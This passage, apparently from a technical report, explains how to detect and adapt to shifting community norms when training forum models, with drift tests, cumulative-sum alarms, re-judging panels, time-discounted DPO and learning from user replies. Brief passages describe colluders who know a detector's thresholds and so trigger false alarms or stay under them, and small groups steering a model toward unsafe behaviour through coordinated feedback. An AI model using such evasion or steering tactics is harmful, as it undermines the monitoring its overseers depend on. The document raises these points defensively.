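Here $N-1$ is the number of users, $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1. But people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so a large community doesn't automatically meet the condition.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to forums, because a norm about jokes has no correct value for members to estimate. But the double counting problem still applies. If a model makes a style common and members then upvote it, those votes are not independent evidence that the style was a good choice.

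For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 AI agents opinions on topics from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" that had seen all their opinions. The agents converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four topics. The agents and the authority used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, so the model's leanings may have contributed to the convergence. The agents were also instructed to consult the authority and received no new outside evidence.

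The real conversations came from WildChat, a year-long record of 167,062 people using a site that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

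Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. People may have used each new version for different tasks. The messages also only show what users wrote about, so they can't be used to tell which replies a community would accept.

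Evidence that models influence human language is stronger. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an examination of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. An analysis attributed the increase to ChatGPT by estimating what would have happened without it. In this case, AI sped up a change in vocabulary. People seem to pick up models' habits, which would slow change only if those habits are old, as an archive-trained model's would be.

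No published study seems to have measured whether norms change more slowly in a community where a model posts often. Researchers could compare subreddits that ban AI-generated text with similar ones that allow it, starting before the bans. They would have to account for AI-written posts that moderators missed, and for the possibility that communities with bans were already more attached to their norms.

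## Detecting that a norm has shifted

A change in the posts that a community accepts doesn't prove that its norms have changed. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$p(\text{post} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(\text{accepted} \mid \text{post})\; p(\text{post})}{p(\text{accepted})}$$

The share of each kind of post among those that survive in the archive depends on both the standard of judgement, $p(\text{accepted} \mid \text{post})$, and what people submit, $p(\text{post})$.

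Suppose half the posts submitted to a forum are jokes, and moderators accept 80% of jokes and 80% of everything else. Half of the accepted posts are then jokes. If that share later falls to a third, moderators may have begun accepting only 40% of jokes, or members may be posting fewer of them. The accepted posts would look the same in either case. The share can also stay at half despite a real change in moderation, if moderators accept only 40% of jokes but jokes grow to two-thirds of submissions.

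Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a detector without labels can find virtual drift or a mixture of virtual and real drift, but not real drift alone. Labels here are decisions to accept or reject. Measures of language such as snapshot cross-entropy have the same limitation. To detect real drift, a developer needs fresh judgements on comparable posts.

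### Two-sample tests on embeddings

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. For text, an encoder first turns each post into a point (an embedding), as in the calculation of acceptance density. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) uses two such tests, one of which is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two months with $n$ posts each, a standard estimate is

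$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} K(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} K(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} K(x_i, y_j)$$

The symbols are:

- $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the embeddings of the first month's posts, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$, those of the second month's
- $K$, a kernel, often the same bell curve as in acceptance density

The first two terms are the average similarity of posts within each month, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between posts from different months. If the average is 0.60 within each month and 0.55 between months, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To judge whether that is large, a program shuffles the posts between the two months many times and recalculates the result each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

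A developer who also has the rejected posts can run the test on all submissions and then on the accepted ones. If submissions have stayed the same but accepted posts have changed, Bayes' rule implies that the standard has changed. This check would miss a shift in which moderators became stricter about everything to the same degree, but the overall acceptance rate would fall.

Tests will find a difference between almost any two months if there are enough posts, because the news changes, but some tests are useless with too few. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that had not changed. The population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised false alarms on 29 of the 30 days with 100 records a day, but on only 1.6 days with 200. MMD raised none with 200 records, but it also almost never detected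 a real change, even when Singh shifted everyone's age by 20 years. Before trusting a detector that raises no alarms, a developer should check that it responds to a change added on purpose.

### Detectors that use the decisions

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, separates the two kinds of drift by training two classifiers to guess whether an item is old or new. One sees only the item, and the other also sees the decision about it. If the decision makes the guess more accurate, people must be judging similar items differently. The method rests on an identity from information theory:

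$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

Here $Z$ is the period an item comes from, $X$ is the item and $Y$ is the decision. $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. The first term on the right measures virtual drift, and the second is zero unless there is real drift. If the two periods have almost no similar items, Oda's detector labels them incomparable, which is sensible for a forum whose members have moved on to entirely new subjects.

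Oda tested drift detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 items, with any change occurring halfway through. A detector that used only the items missed every pure change in the rule for judging them. Detectors that tracked a model's errors caught many of those changes, but couldn't tell them from changes in the items. Oda's method identified the type of drift correctly every time and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, though with so few runs its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 9%.

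Knowing the type of change can save labeling work. When only the items had changed, retraining on 2,000 new labels raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. But the method needed 500 to 1,650 items to detect a change, or about two and a half to eight months of posts on a forum with 200 posts a month. The streams also followed much simpler rules than moderators do.

### Cumulative-sum alarms

A norm can shift by too little for any one month to stand out. A cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls until they become convincing. To detect a fall in the acceptance of one type of post, a developer can calculate each month

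$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (a_0 - a_t) - \delta\big)$$

The symbols are:

- $a_0$, the normal acceptance rate for this type of post, and $a_t$, its rate in month $t$
- $\delta$, the allowance, a shortfall that the developer is willing to ignore
- $S_t$, the running sum, which starts at zero and sets off an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $h$

Suppose acceptance falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and stays there, with an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.12. Each month then adds 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 to the sum, which reaches 0.15 in the third month and sets off the alarm. In a month with no shortfall, the allowance reduces any accumulated sum. Detecting a rise in acceptance requires a second sum with the sign of the difference reversed.

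Developers can also update the sum after every decision. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) applies this method to hospital complications, with weights that depend on the normal rate and the worst acceptable rate. To detect a rise in a forum's rejection rate from 20% to 30%, developers would add $\log(0.30/0.20)$, about 0.41, for each rejection and subtract about 0.13 for each acceptance.

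For sums of this kind with a threshold of $h$, *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of $e^h$ observations on the average wait for a false alarm. A threshold of 10.1 therefore allows at most one false alarm every 24,000 posts on average, or ten years at 200 posts a month. After the change, the sum grows by about 0.028 per post and reaches the threshold in roughly 360 posts, or less than two months.

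### False alarms at 200 posts a month

With 200 posts of the same type each month and a true acceptance rate of 0.80, chance moves the monthly rate by about 0.03. The monthly alarm described above would then practically never go off by mistake, but its allowance is too large, because a lasting fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would take about ten years on average to set it off. Reducing the allowance to 0.02 cuts that to about seven months, and chance would still cause less than one false alarm a century.

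If 200 is the forum's total, dividing it equally among ten types of post leaves 20 of each, and chance then moves each type's monthly rate by about 0.09. With the original allowance of 0.05, a single type produces a false alarm about every 20 months, and ten types together produce one about every two months. Norm intensity and crystallization could help a developer choose a few norms to watch instead.

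Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when several are run. Singh concludes that it greatly reduces false alarms but makes detectors less sensitive. The paper's detailed results don't support the claim about false alarms, because they list the same number with and without the correction.

These calculations also assume that every decision is independent. In practice, one argument can produce dozens of removals in a day, so monthly rates vary more than they would if decisions were independent. Hubig and colleagues simulated 100,000 stable histories and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. A developer could set a threshold in a similar way, using real months in which the community's standards appeared stable.

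A change in the mix of posts can set off the alarm as well. Suppose moderators accept 90% of posts with a clear question and 60% of those with a vague one. If the share of vague posts rises from a third to two-thirds, the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 70%, and the alarm goes off in the third month although nobody has changed their standards. Hospital researchers face the same problem when patients become sicker. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a changing mix of patients considerably affects false alarms, even on charts that adjust for risk.

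The forum's alarm could use a similar adjustment. The developer would compare each month's rate with the rate predicted under the old standard for that month's posts, instead of with 0.80. The alarm would be only as reliable as that prediction. If a model trained on old decisions makes errors on posts about a new subject, the alarm may go off even though the norm hasn't changed.

### Re-judging a fixed panel of old posts

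Asking people to judge the same old posts again avoids the problem of a changing mix of posts. Examiners have long done this with test answers. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress has current scorers rescore answers from an earlier assessment, then compares the new scores with the original ones to check that scoring has stayed consistent.

How a developer chooses the panel matters. Suppose moderators accept 90% of posts and their standard hasn't changed, but they are inconsistent about borderline cases. When they judge the same posts again, they reverse 5% of their acceptances and 45% of their removals. The table shows the results for 200 posts.

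| Panel | Accepted posts now removed | Removed posts now accepted | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 accepted, 20 removed | 9 | 9 | None |
| 100 accepted, 100 removed | 5 | 45 | 40 more posts accepted |

The second panel makes the moderators look far more lenient, though nothing has changed. Its ratio of removals to acceptances is nine times the forum's. Comparing the number of reversals in each direction is therefore a fair check only if the panel has the same ratio as the forum.

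Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in simulated test scoring. The usual comparison of old and new scores produced far too many false alarms when panels had equal numbers from each score category. They solve this by treating each original score separately and comparing the later rescoring with a second scoring done at the time of the first. On a forum, this would mean measuring the moderators' normal inconsistency separately for acceptances and removals, so the panel's mix of the two no longer matters.

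With this method, the false alarm rate averaged about 2% for every way of choosing the panel. The few conditions with higher rates mostly had panels of only 50 answers. Panels of 50 were also much worse than larger panels at detecting moderate changes, so a forum should probably use several hundred posts.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the effect of a rule change on decisions. Experts label a set of posts under the old policy and again under the new one. Comparing the labels shows which posts the change affects before the company changes its enforcement. Here, the company already knows that its policy has changed. Re-judging the same posts when no rule has changed could reveal unwritten drift, but experts who follow the written policy closely might miss it, so ordinary moderators or members would be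 better judges.

A panel also becomes dated, because it contains nothing about subjects that appeared later and people may no longer understand its references. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), Pinterest tests its language-model labels on regularly refreshed expert-labelled sets and also sends a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers. A forum could keep part of its panel fixed and replace the rest every few months.

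For a model that writes replies, the panel should contain pairs of replies with their prompts. Moderators' decisions show whether a reply is still allowed, but only a comparison shows whether members still prefer it.

### DriftGuard's five monitors

*DriftGuard* combines several kinds of signal in a system for detecting toxic comments. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, compare a new batch of comments with a reference batch using five monitors, two of which have two measures each:

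- **Global text** compares how often short sequences of characters appear.
- **Identity-related harm** tracks attacks on people's identities, using human annotations.
- **Uncertainty** rises when the classifier makes more predictions close to even odds.
- **Toxic risk** tracks how toxic the classifier thinks the comments are.
- **False-negative risk** is the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier misses.

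If any measure exceeds its threshold, the system updates the classifier on selected recent examples. The first test compared earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites, with comments from 2017.

| Measure | Threshold | Civil Comments, change by 2017 | Jigsaw to DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Share of identity attacks | 0.005 | +0.0325 (alarm) | Not available |
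| Mean identity-attack score | 0.01 | +0.0313 (alarm) | Not available |
| Mean uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
| Mean predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| Predicted share of toxic comments | Not given | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
| False-negative risk | 0.005 | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

On Civil Comments, identity-related harm increased while the global text distance stayed well below its threshold. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring the text as a whole is not enough, because a harmful change can be concentrated in a small part of it.

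That conclusion is reasonable, but the results are less encouraging for a live system. All three measures that raised an alarm on Civil Comments depended on human labels. The false-negative monitor used the true labels, which a live system wouldn't have straight away. None of the four measures that a system could calculate by itself raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues suggest replacing the true labels with delayed reviews or weaker signals of harm, but they didn't test these.

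The second test compared two different datasets rather than data from two dates. Xin and colleagues trained the classifier on Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to challenge hate-speech classifiers. The alarms show that the monitors respond to very different data, but they provide little evidence that the monitors would detect gradual change in one community. Even in this test, the global text monitor did not raise an alarm.

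Xin and colleagues also don't report how often the system raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Because any one measure can trigger an update, adding measures makes false alarms more likely. The thresholds would be far too low for a small forum, because with 200 comments a month, a change of 0.005 is a single comment.

Finally, the labels in both tests describe toxicity, not what a community accepted. An increase in identity attacks could mean that a community had become more tolerant of them or that its moderators had more to remove.

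### Delayed votes, manipulation and new moderators

Late labels delay the detection of real drift. In Oda's experiments, detection took 1,300 items when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 items late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 items late. Detecting virtual drift requires no labels, so the delay made no difference there.

Votes also cause a problem because they accumulate over time. If a developer downloads a forum in December, posts from January have had most of a year to collect upvotes, while the newest have had only days. If "accepted" means at least five upvotes, acceptance will appear to have fallen recently even if the norm hasn't changed. The developer can avoid this by comparing posts' scores at the same age, such as one week after posting. On Reddit, which publishes only running totals, this requires downloading the scores repeatedly.

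A surge of newcomers can also set off an alarm. In the earlier example, the sober reply's share of the vote fell from 70% to 44% in the first month. With an allowance of 0.05, that month alone adds 0.21 to the sum, which is above the threshold of 0.12. The alarm would prompt the developer to retrain when the votes were least reliable.

People may manipulate votes deliberately. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a detector for harmful norms among simulated software agents and assumes that some agents know its thresholds. These agents can collude to trigger false alarms, or misbehave too little to be detected. On a forum, a group that lowered the acceptance of some type of post by four points would rarely set off an alarm with a five-point allowance. In the simulations, the detector took a median of 71 steps to detect violations, but this result doesn't show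 how well it would work against people buying votes. Comparing votes with moderators' removals and with a panel of known members would make manipulation harder.

Changes in staff are harder to classify. If a strict new moderator removes posts that colleagues would have kept, that is real drift by definition, but the drift may end when the moderator leaves, and other members may not share the new standard. Giving new and experienced moderators the same panel would show whether the change is limited to a few people. Lu and colleagues describe a related check for RedNote, in which moderators review a sample of logged cases to see whether the recorded labels match their own judgement under the current policy.

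The effects of new software can also look like a change in norms. Pinterest regularly reruns the same language model with the same prompt on an unchanged set of posts. Tian and colleagues point out that if the results differ, the cause must be technical, such as a bug or random variation in the model's output. A forum that uses AutoModerator should record every change to its filters, because a new banned word can cause hundreds of removals overnight.

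### Communities with few decisions

Very small communities may not make enough decisions for any automatic alarm to work. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. At the smallest size, most of their charts failed to detect worse performance within a year. For one group of low-risk patients, the calculated threshold was zero, so the chart raised an alarm after every patient.

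A forum with seven borderline posts a year would have the same difficulty. Its developer could combine several months of posts or watch only for large changes, but would notice a shift later either way. A panel is more practical because it doesn't depend on how many new posts arrive. Even if only 15 people post in a month, a few moderators can re-judge 200 old posts in an afternoon.

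## Updating a model as norms change

A developer who has detected a shift still has an archive that mostly records the old norm. Deleting everything from before the change would discard evidence about the norms that stayed the same and, if the change is recent, leave too little to train on. Methods for updating a model differ mainly in how much of the older data they keep.

### Weighting preference pairs by age

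Son and colleagues keep old preference pairs but give them less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), lets the hidden reward depend on time. The chance that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $a'$ at time $t$ becomes

$$p(a \succ a' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$$

The aim is to learn the reward at the present time, $T$. Ordinary DPO adds up one term for each pair. NS-DPO multiplies each term by a discount factor raised to the power of the pair's age:

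$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_{i} -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The new symbols are:

- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1
- $t_i$, the time step in which people expressed preference $i$

The newest pairs come from step $T-1$, so their exponent is zero and their weight is 1. With monthly steps and a discount factor of 0.95, pairs a year older have a weight of 0.54, and pairs ten years older 0.002. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary DPO.

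The method needs the date of each preference, which many forum archives lack. A developer who uses the date of the post instead will heavily discount a 2012 answer even if most of its votes came last year.

Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap in reward between the trained model and the best possible model for today's preferences. The limit grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs. Halving it therefore takes sixteen times as many pairs, whereas standard methods need only four times as many when preferences are fixed. Total drift includes every movement, so if a preference rises and then returns to its old level, both changes count.

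The proof covers a simple class of models and assumes that drift has a known limit and that every time step has a similar number of pairs. Stack Overflow would violate the last assumption because new questions there have almost stopped.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated drift rather than observing it in a real community. They changed the source of the preferences partway through 100 artificial time steps and measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks in the order preferred at the end of the simulation.

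A small mathematical test had 20 pairs per step. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, shifted gradually for the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 80% with any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97. Training only on a window of recent steps worked about as well when the window matched the final stable period, but wider windows included conflicting preferences and did worse.

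The other experiments used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters:

- **Opinions from different countries.** Answers to survey questions moved gradually from US opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- **A sudden change of judge.** One reward model supplied the preferences before step 51, 66 or 81, and another supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points when the change was late and affected most pairs.
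- **From helpfulness to safety.** The preferences first rewarded helpful replies and later safe ones. NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when the change was gradual.

In the test with countries, adding the time step to each prompt, without discounting, didn't meaningfully improve on ordinary DPO. Labelling prompts with a subreddit's name helped slightly in *ComPO*, but a developer can't assume from this that labelling them with a date will work.

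The simulated changes were very large. NS-DPO performed about the same as ordinary DPO when the old and new judges disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer. A real forum that stops welcoming jokes would probably reverse a much smaller share of its preferences. Discounting older data might still help with jokes, but an average over all posts could hide the improvement.

For the sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues also calculated the discount factor from the known date of the change. A change at step 80 of 100 gives a factor of 0.77. A forum's developer would have to estimate that date from an alarm or a panel, so these results show how well discounting can work with better information than a developer would usually have.

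### The 120-month archive with a discount

Discounting makes a large difference in the earlier example, where a forum accepted one style for 120 months and then switched overnight. Suppose that the number of replies per month stays the same. After $s$ months, the total weights of the new and old replies are

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{1-\gamma^{s}}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{old}} = \gamma^{s}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{120}}{1-\gamma}$$

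With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the two become equal after about 13.5 months. Without a discount, that takes ten years.

The price is a smaller effective sample, which is the number of equally weighted months that would give equally precise estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of month $j$. For a long archive, the formula gives approximately $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, or 39 months when $\gamma$ is 0.95. The table shows the trade-off for a 120-month archive.

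| Monthly discount factor | Months until the new style overtakes | Effective months of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 |
| 0.98 | 32 | 83 |
| 0.99 | 53 | 107 |
| 1 (no discount) | 120 | 120 |

The loss of data matters most for norms with few examples. Suppose 55% of members have always preferred short answers to long ones, and the archive has two comparisons a month. A developer who weights all 240 comparisons equally would find a majority for long answers by chance about 6% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the risk rises to about 19%, even though the norm never changed.

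Son and colleagues found no such penalty when they tested NS-DPO on preferences that didn't drift, but they had 10,000 pairs. Even after discounting, those were worth about 3,850 equally weighted pairs. A large subreddit might have that many, but a small one probably wouldn't.

A single discount factor also can't suit a sudden change in norms, after which a model should ideally ignore all earlier replies and weight all later ones equally. A factor of 0.95 gives the old style more than half the weight throughout the first year. After five years, the old style still gets about 5% of the weight, and the effective sample is only 39 months even though 60 months of replies follow the current norm. Developers could discount old data differently for different features of posts, for example by using a cutoff date for jokes and no discount for answer length.

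A model trained with discounted DPO keeps adjusting after the new style overtakes the old one. If every recent voter prefers the new style, the model assigns it a preference probability of only 46% after one year, 71% after two and 84% after three. Gerard and Volkova's density method would switch all at once. Its discount has to go into the density calculation. Discounting only the DPO loss would come too late, because pairs labelled using a density calculated from the whole archive would already favour the old style.

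A discount also limits the damage when a site is losing members. If the number of replies falls to 1% of its old level when the norm changes, the new style overtakes the old one after about 90 months with a discount factor of 0.95, compared with 1,000 years without a discount.

Discounting old votes slowly gives some protection against a surge of newcomers. In the earlier example, the share of votes for sober replies fell from 70% to 44% in a single month. In a long archive discounted by a factor of 0.95, that share would fall only to 67%. A factor of 0.5 would adapt to a real change within about a month, but the same surge would lower the share to 51%.

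### Penalties for forgetting old behaviour

Continual preference learning updates the existing model on new preferences and penalizes it for losing old behaviour. The penalty addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages abilities the model already had. For example, a model updated only on recent arguments about AI-generated posts might become worse at answering questions about Python.

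In a simple version, the developer minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\pi) + \lambda\, D(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)$$

The symbols are:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$, the loss on current preferences
- $D$, a measure of how far the updated model's probabilities are from the old model's
- $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty

*Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to update language models, describes two methods of this kind. COPR works out an ideal distribution of replies for each earlier task and penalizes later departures from it. CPPO weights each training sample to balance learning against retention, and reinforces behaviour that earns a high reward. Wang and colleagues call the area relatively underexplored.

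The penalty can preserve exactly the norm that should go. Suppose that the old model chooses a joke over a sober reply 90% of the time, but only 10% of current members prefer the joke. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old model, a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the loss is lowest when the updated model chooses the joke with probability

$$p = \frac{0.10 + 0.90\,\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

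With $\lambda = 1$, the model jokes half the time. If the developer repeats the update, comparing with the latest model each time, the figure falls to 30% and then 20%. Each update leaves a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the gap, so the penalty acts like a discount factor. With monthly updates and $\lambda = 19$, the factor is 0.95 per month. But if the developer keeps comparing with the original model, the figure stays at 50%.

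The reference model in DPO can have the same effect. Suppose a developer uses the outdated model as the reference and trains on the same preferences as before. If $\tau$ is 1, the old model's nine-to-one odds in favor of the joke exactly cancel the members' nine-to-one preference against it, so the updated model is equally likely to give either reply. With a $\tau$ of 0.1, which Son and colleagues used for their language models, the members' preference easily outweighs the old model's odds. Starting again from a model that never trained on the archive avoids the problem.

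In a later survey, *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) recognize that preferences need different treatment from other knowledge. They write that continual alignment methods have to reweight competing preferences, because not everything a model learned in the past is equally reusable. A model trained on a site's posts from 2015 may have learned facts about Python that are still true and a view of jokes that the site no longer holds.

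A developer could use a panel of re-judged posts to decide where the penalty should apply. The penalty would cover kinds of post on which judgements have stayed the same, but not those on which they have reversed. A panel can't cover everything, so the updated model would still need tests of accuracy and safety.

### Learning from replies to the model

A model that posts on a forum also receives comments there, such as a complaint that its answer is too casual. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to train on such comments without votes or preference pairs:

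1. The model writes a reply, and a user responds to it.
2. The program gives the same model the original prompt again, now with the user's response added.
3. For each word or word fragment (token) of the original reply, it compares the probability with and without that extra information.
4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The signal for each token is

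$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is token $i$ of the reply, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $o$ is the user's response. Suppose "Hey" had a probability of 0.20 at the start of an email, but only 0.02 once the model's input includes the user's request for a formal tone. The signal is then log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. When users changed the subject instead of commenting on the reply, the signals were close to zero.

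Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on a user who switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual replies to detailed and professional ones. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, quickly reversed what it had learned. In a related test where the preference stayed the same, the trained model's replies won more than 85% of comparisons with the original model's after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200.

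These users were also simulated. A larger Qwen model wrote their responses and judged the results, so the comments were probably much more regular than those on a real forum. A single user with one clear preference is much easier to follow than a community whose members disagree.

Training on real conversations had smaller effects. After training on 14,000 conversations between users and older OpenAI models, Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares replies, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the assistant's replies in those conversations, its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from weaker models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Imitating old replies can therefore make a model worse even when the data is real and plentiful.

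The same speed makes the method easy to manipulate. If 50 responses can change a model's style, a small group could do so by replying to every post the model makes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. A forum would have to limit each member's influence on the model.

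Another approach stores corrections as notes and leaves the model unchanged. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that keep editable notes on each user's preferences. The agents did household and shopping tasks for simulated users, and the researchers replaced the users' preferences halfway through. The table shows how often the agents succeeded on new tasks after they had a chance to learn the new preferences.

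| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asked questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Accepted corrections afterwards | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Did both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, agents that only asked questions and noted the answers did worse than agents that kept no notes. Once an agent had noted a user's favourite drink, it stopped asking, so it never found out that the favourite had changed. A model trained on old archives has a similar weakness, because it has plenty of strong but outdated evidence of a community's norms.

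Moderators can also easily inspect and delete notes, which is difficult with a preference learned during training. But the simulated users corrected every mistake, whereas forum members often ignore a bad post or downvote it without explanation. The model can't learn from either response what to write instead.

### Training on the hardest recent examples

When one of DriftGuard's monitors raises an alarm, the system retrains its classifier on 800 recent comments. Xin and colleagues call this selection a hard mix, made up of 280 toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, 200 that involve attacks on people's identity, 200 harmless ones that it is likely to flag and 120 that it classifies with low confidence. They compared retraining on this mix with no update and with retraining on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless.

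| Test | Update | Toxic recall | Toxic and missed, as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, later year | None | 0.845 | 0.077 | 0.815 |
| | Random | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.824 |
| | Hard mix | 0.878 | 0.061 | 0.833 |
| Jigsaw to DynaHate | None | 0.711 | 0.159 | 0.557 |
| | Random | 0.817 | 0.079 | 0.586 |
| | Hard mix | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.601 |

Even a random update produced much of the improvement on DynaHate. It's unclear whether the hard mix was better, because the figures for the random update contradict each other. All three versions of the classifier were tested on the same comments, and the results without an update and with the hard mix both imply that half of the Civil Comments test was toxic. If so, and if the toxic comments that the random update missed made up only 5% of the test, its recall must have been about 0.90, which is higher than the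 hard mix's. The DynaHate figures have the same problem, and the random update's recall there would be about 0.86.

The hard mix also needs more than 800 labels, because somebody must label all the candidates to find the toxic comments that the classifier misses. Xin and colleagues set aside another half of the recent comments to adjust the score at which the updated classifiers flag a comment. The original classifier kept its old cutoff, so some of the improvement may have come from this adjustment rather than the training.

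Selecting hard examples is riskier for norms than for toxicity, because many of a model's apparent mistakes reflect inconsistent moderation. In the earlier blind review example, moderators disagreed with 28% of old decisions, but only about 38% of those disagreements reflected a real change. A developer who trained only on the disagreements would mostly teach the model noise. If the model writes replies, the developer could reduce this problem by having several members judge each difficult pair before training on it.

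One update is not enough, no matter how a developer selects the examples. In the Stack Exchange test, most of the benefit of retraining disappeared within 13 weeks.

### Reading the current rules

A model can follow a new written rule without retraining if the developer puts the rule in its prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models built to take a policy and a piece of content and produce a decision with the reasoning behind it. A developer changes the standard by editing the policy. An ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy means collecting new labels and training again.

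OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models they were built from. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better, and that its reasoning models take a lot of time and computing power.

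OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chatting with users, so a developer would use one to check a writing model's drafts. The developer could also put the rules in the writing model's prompt.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with past decisions as guidance for recent models. They labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network, according to its published policy. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy in its prompt and 0.59 with examples of earlier decisions. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. With the examples, Gemini took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, and open models took more than six times as long.

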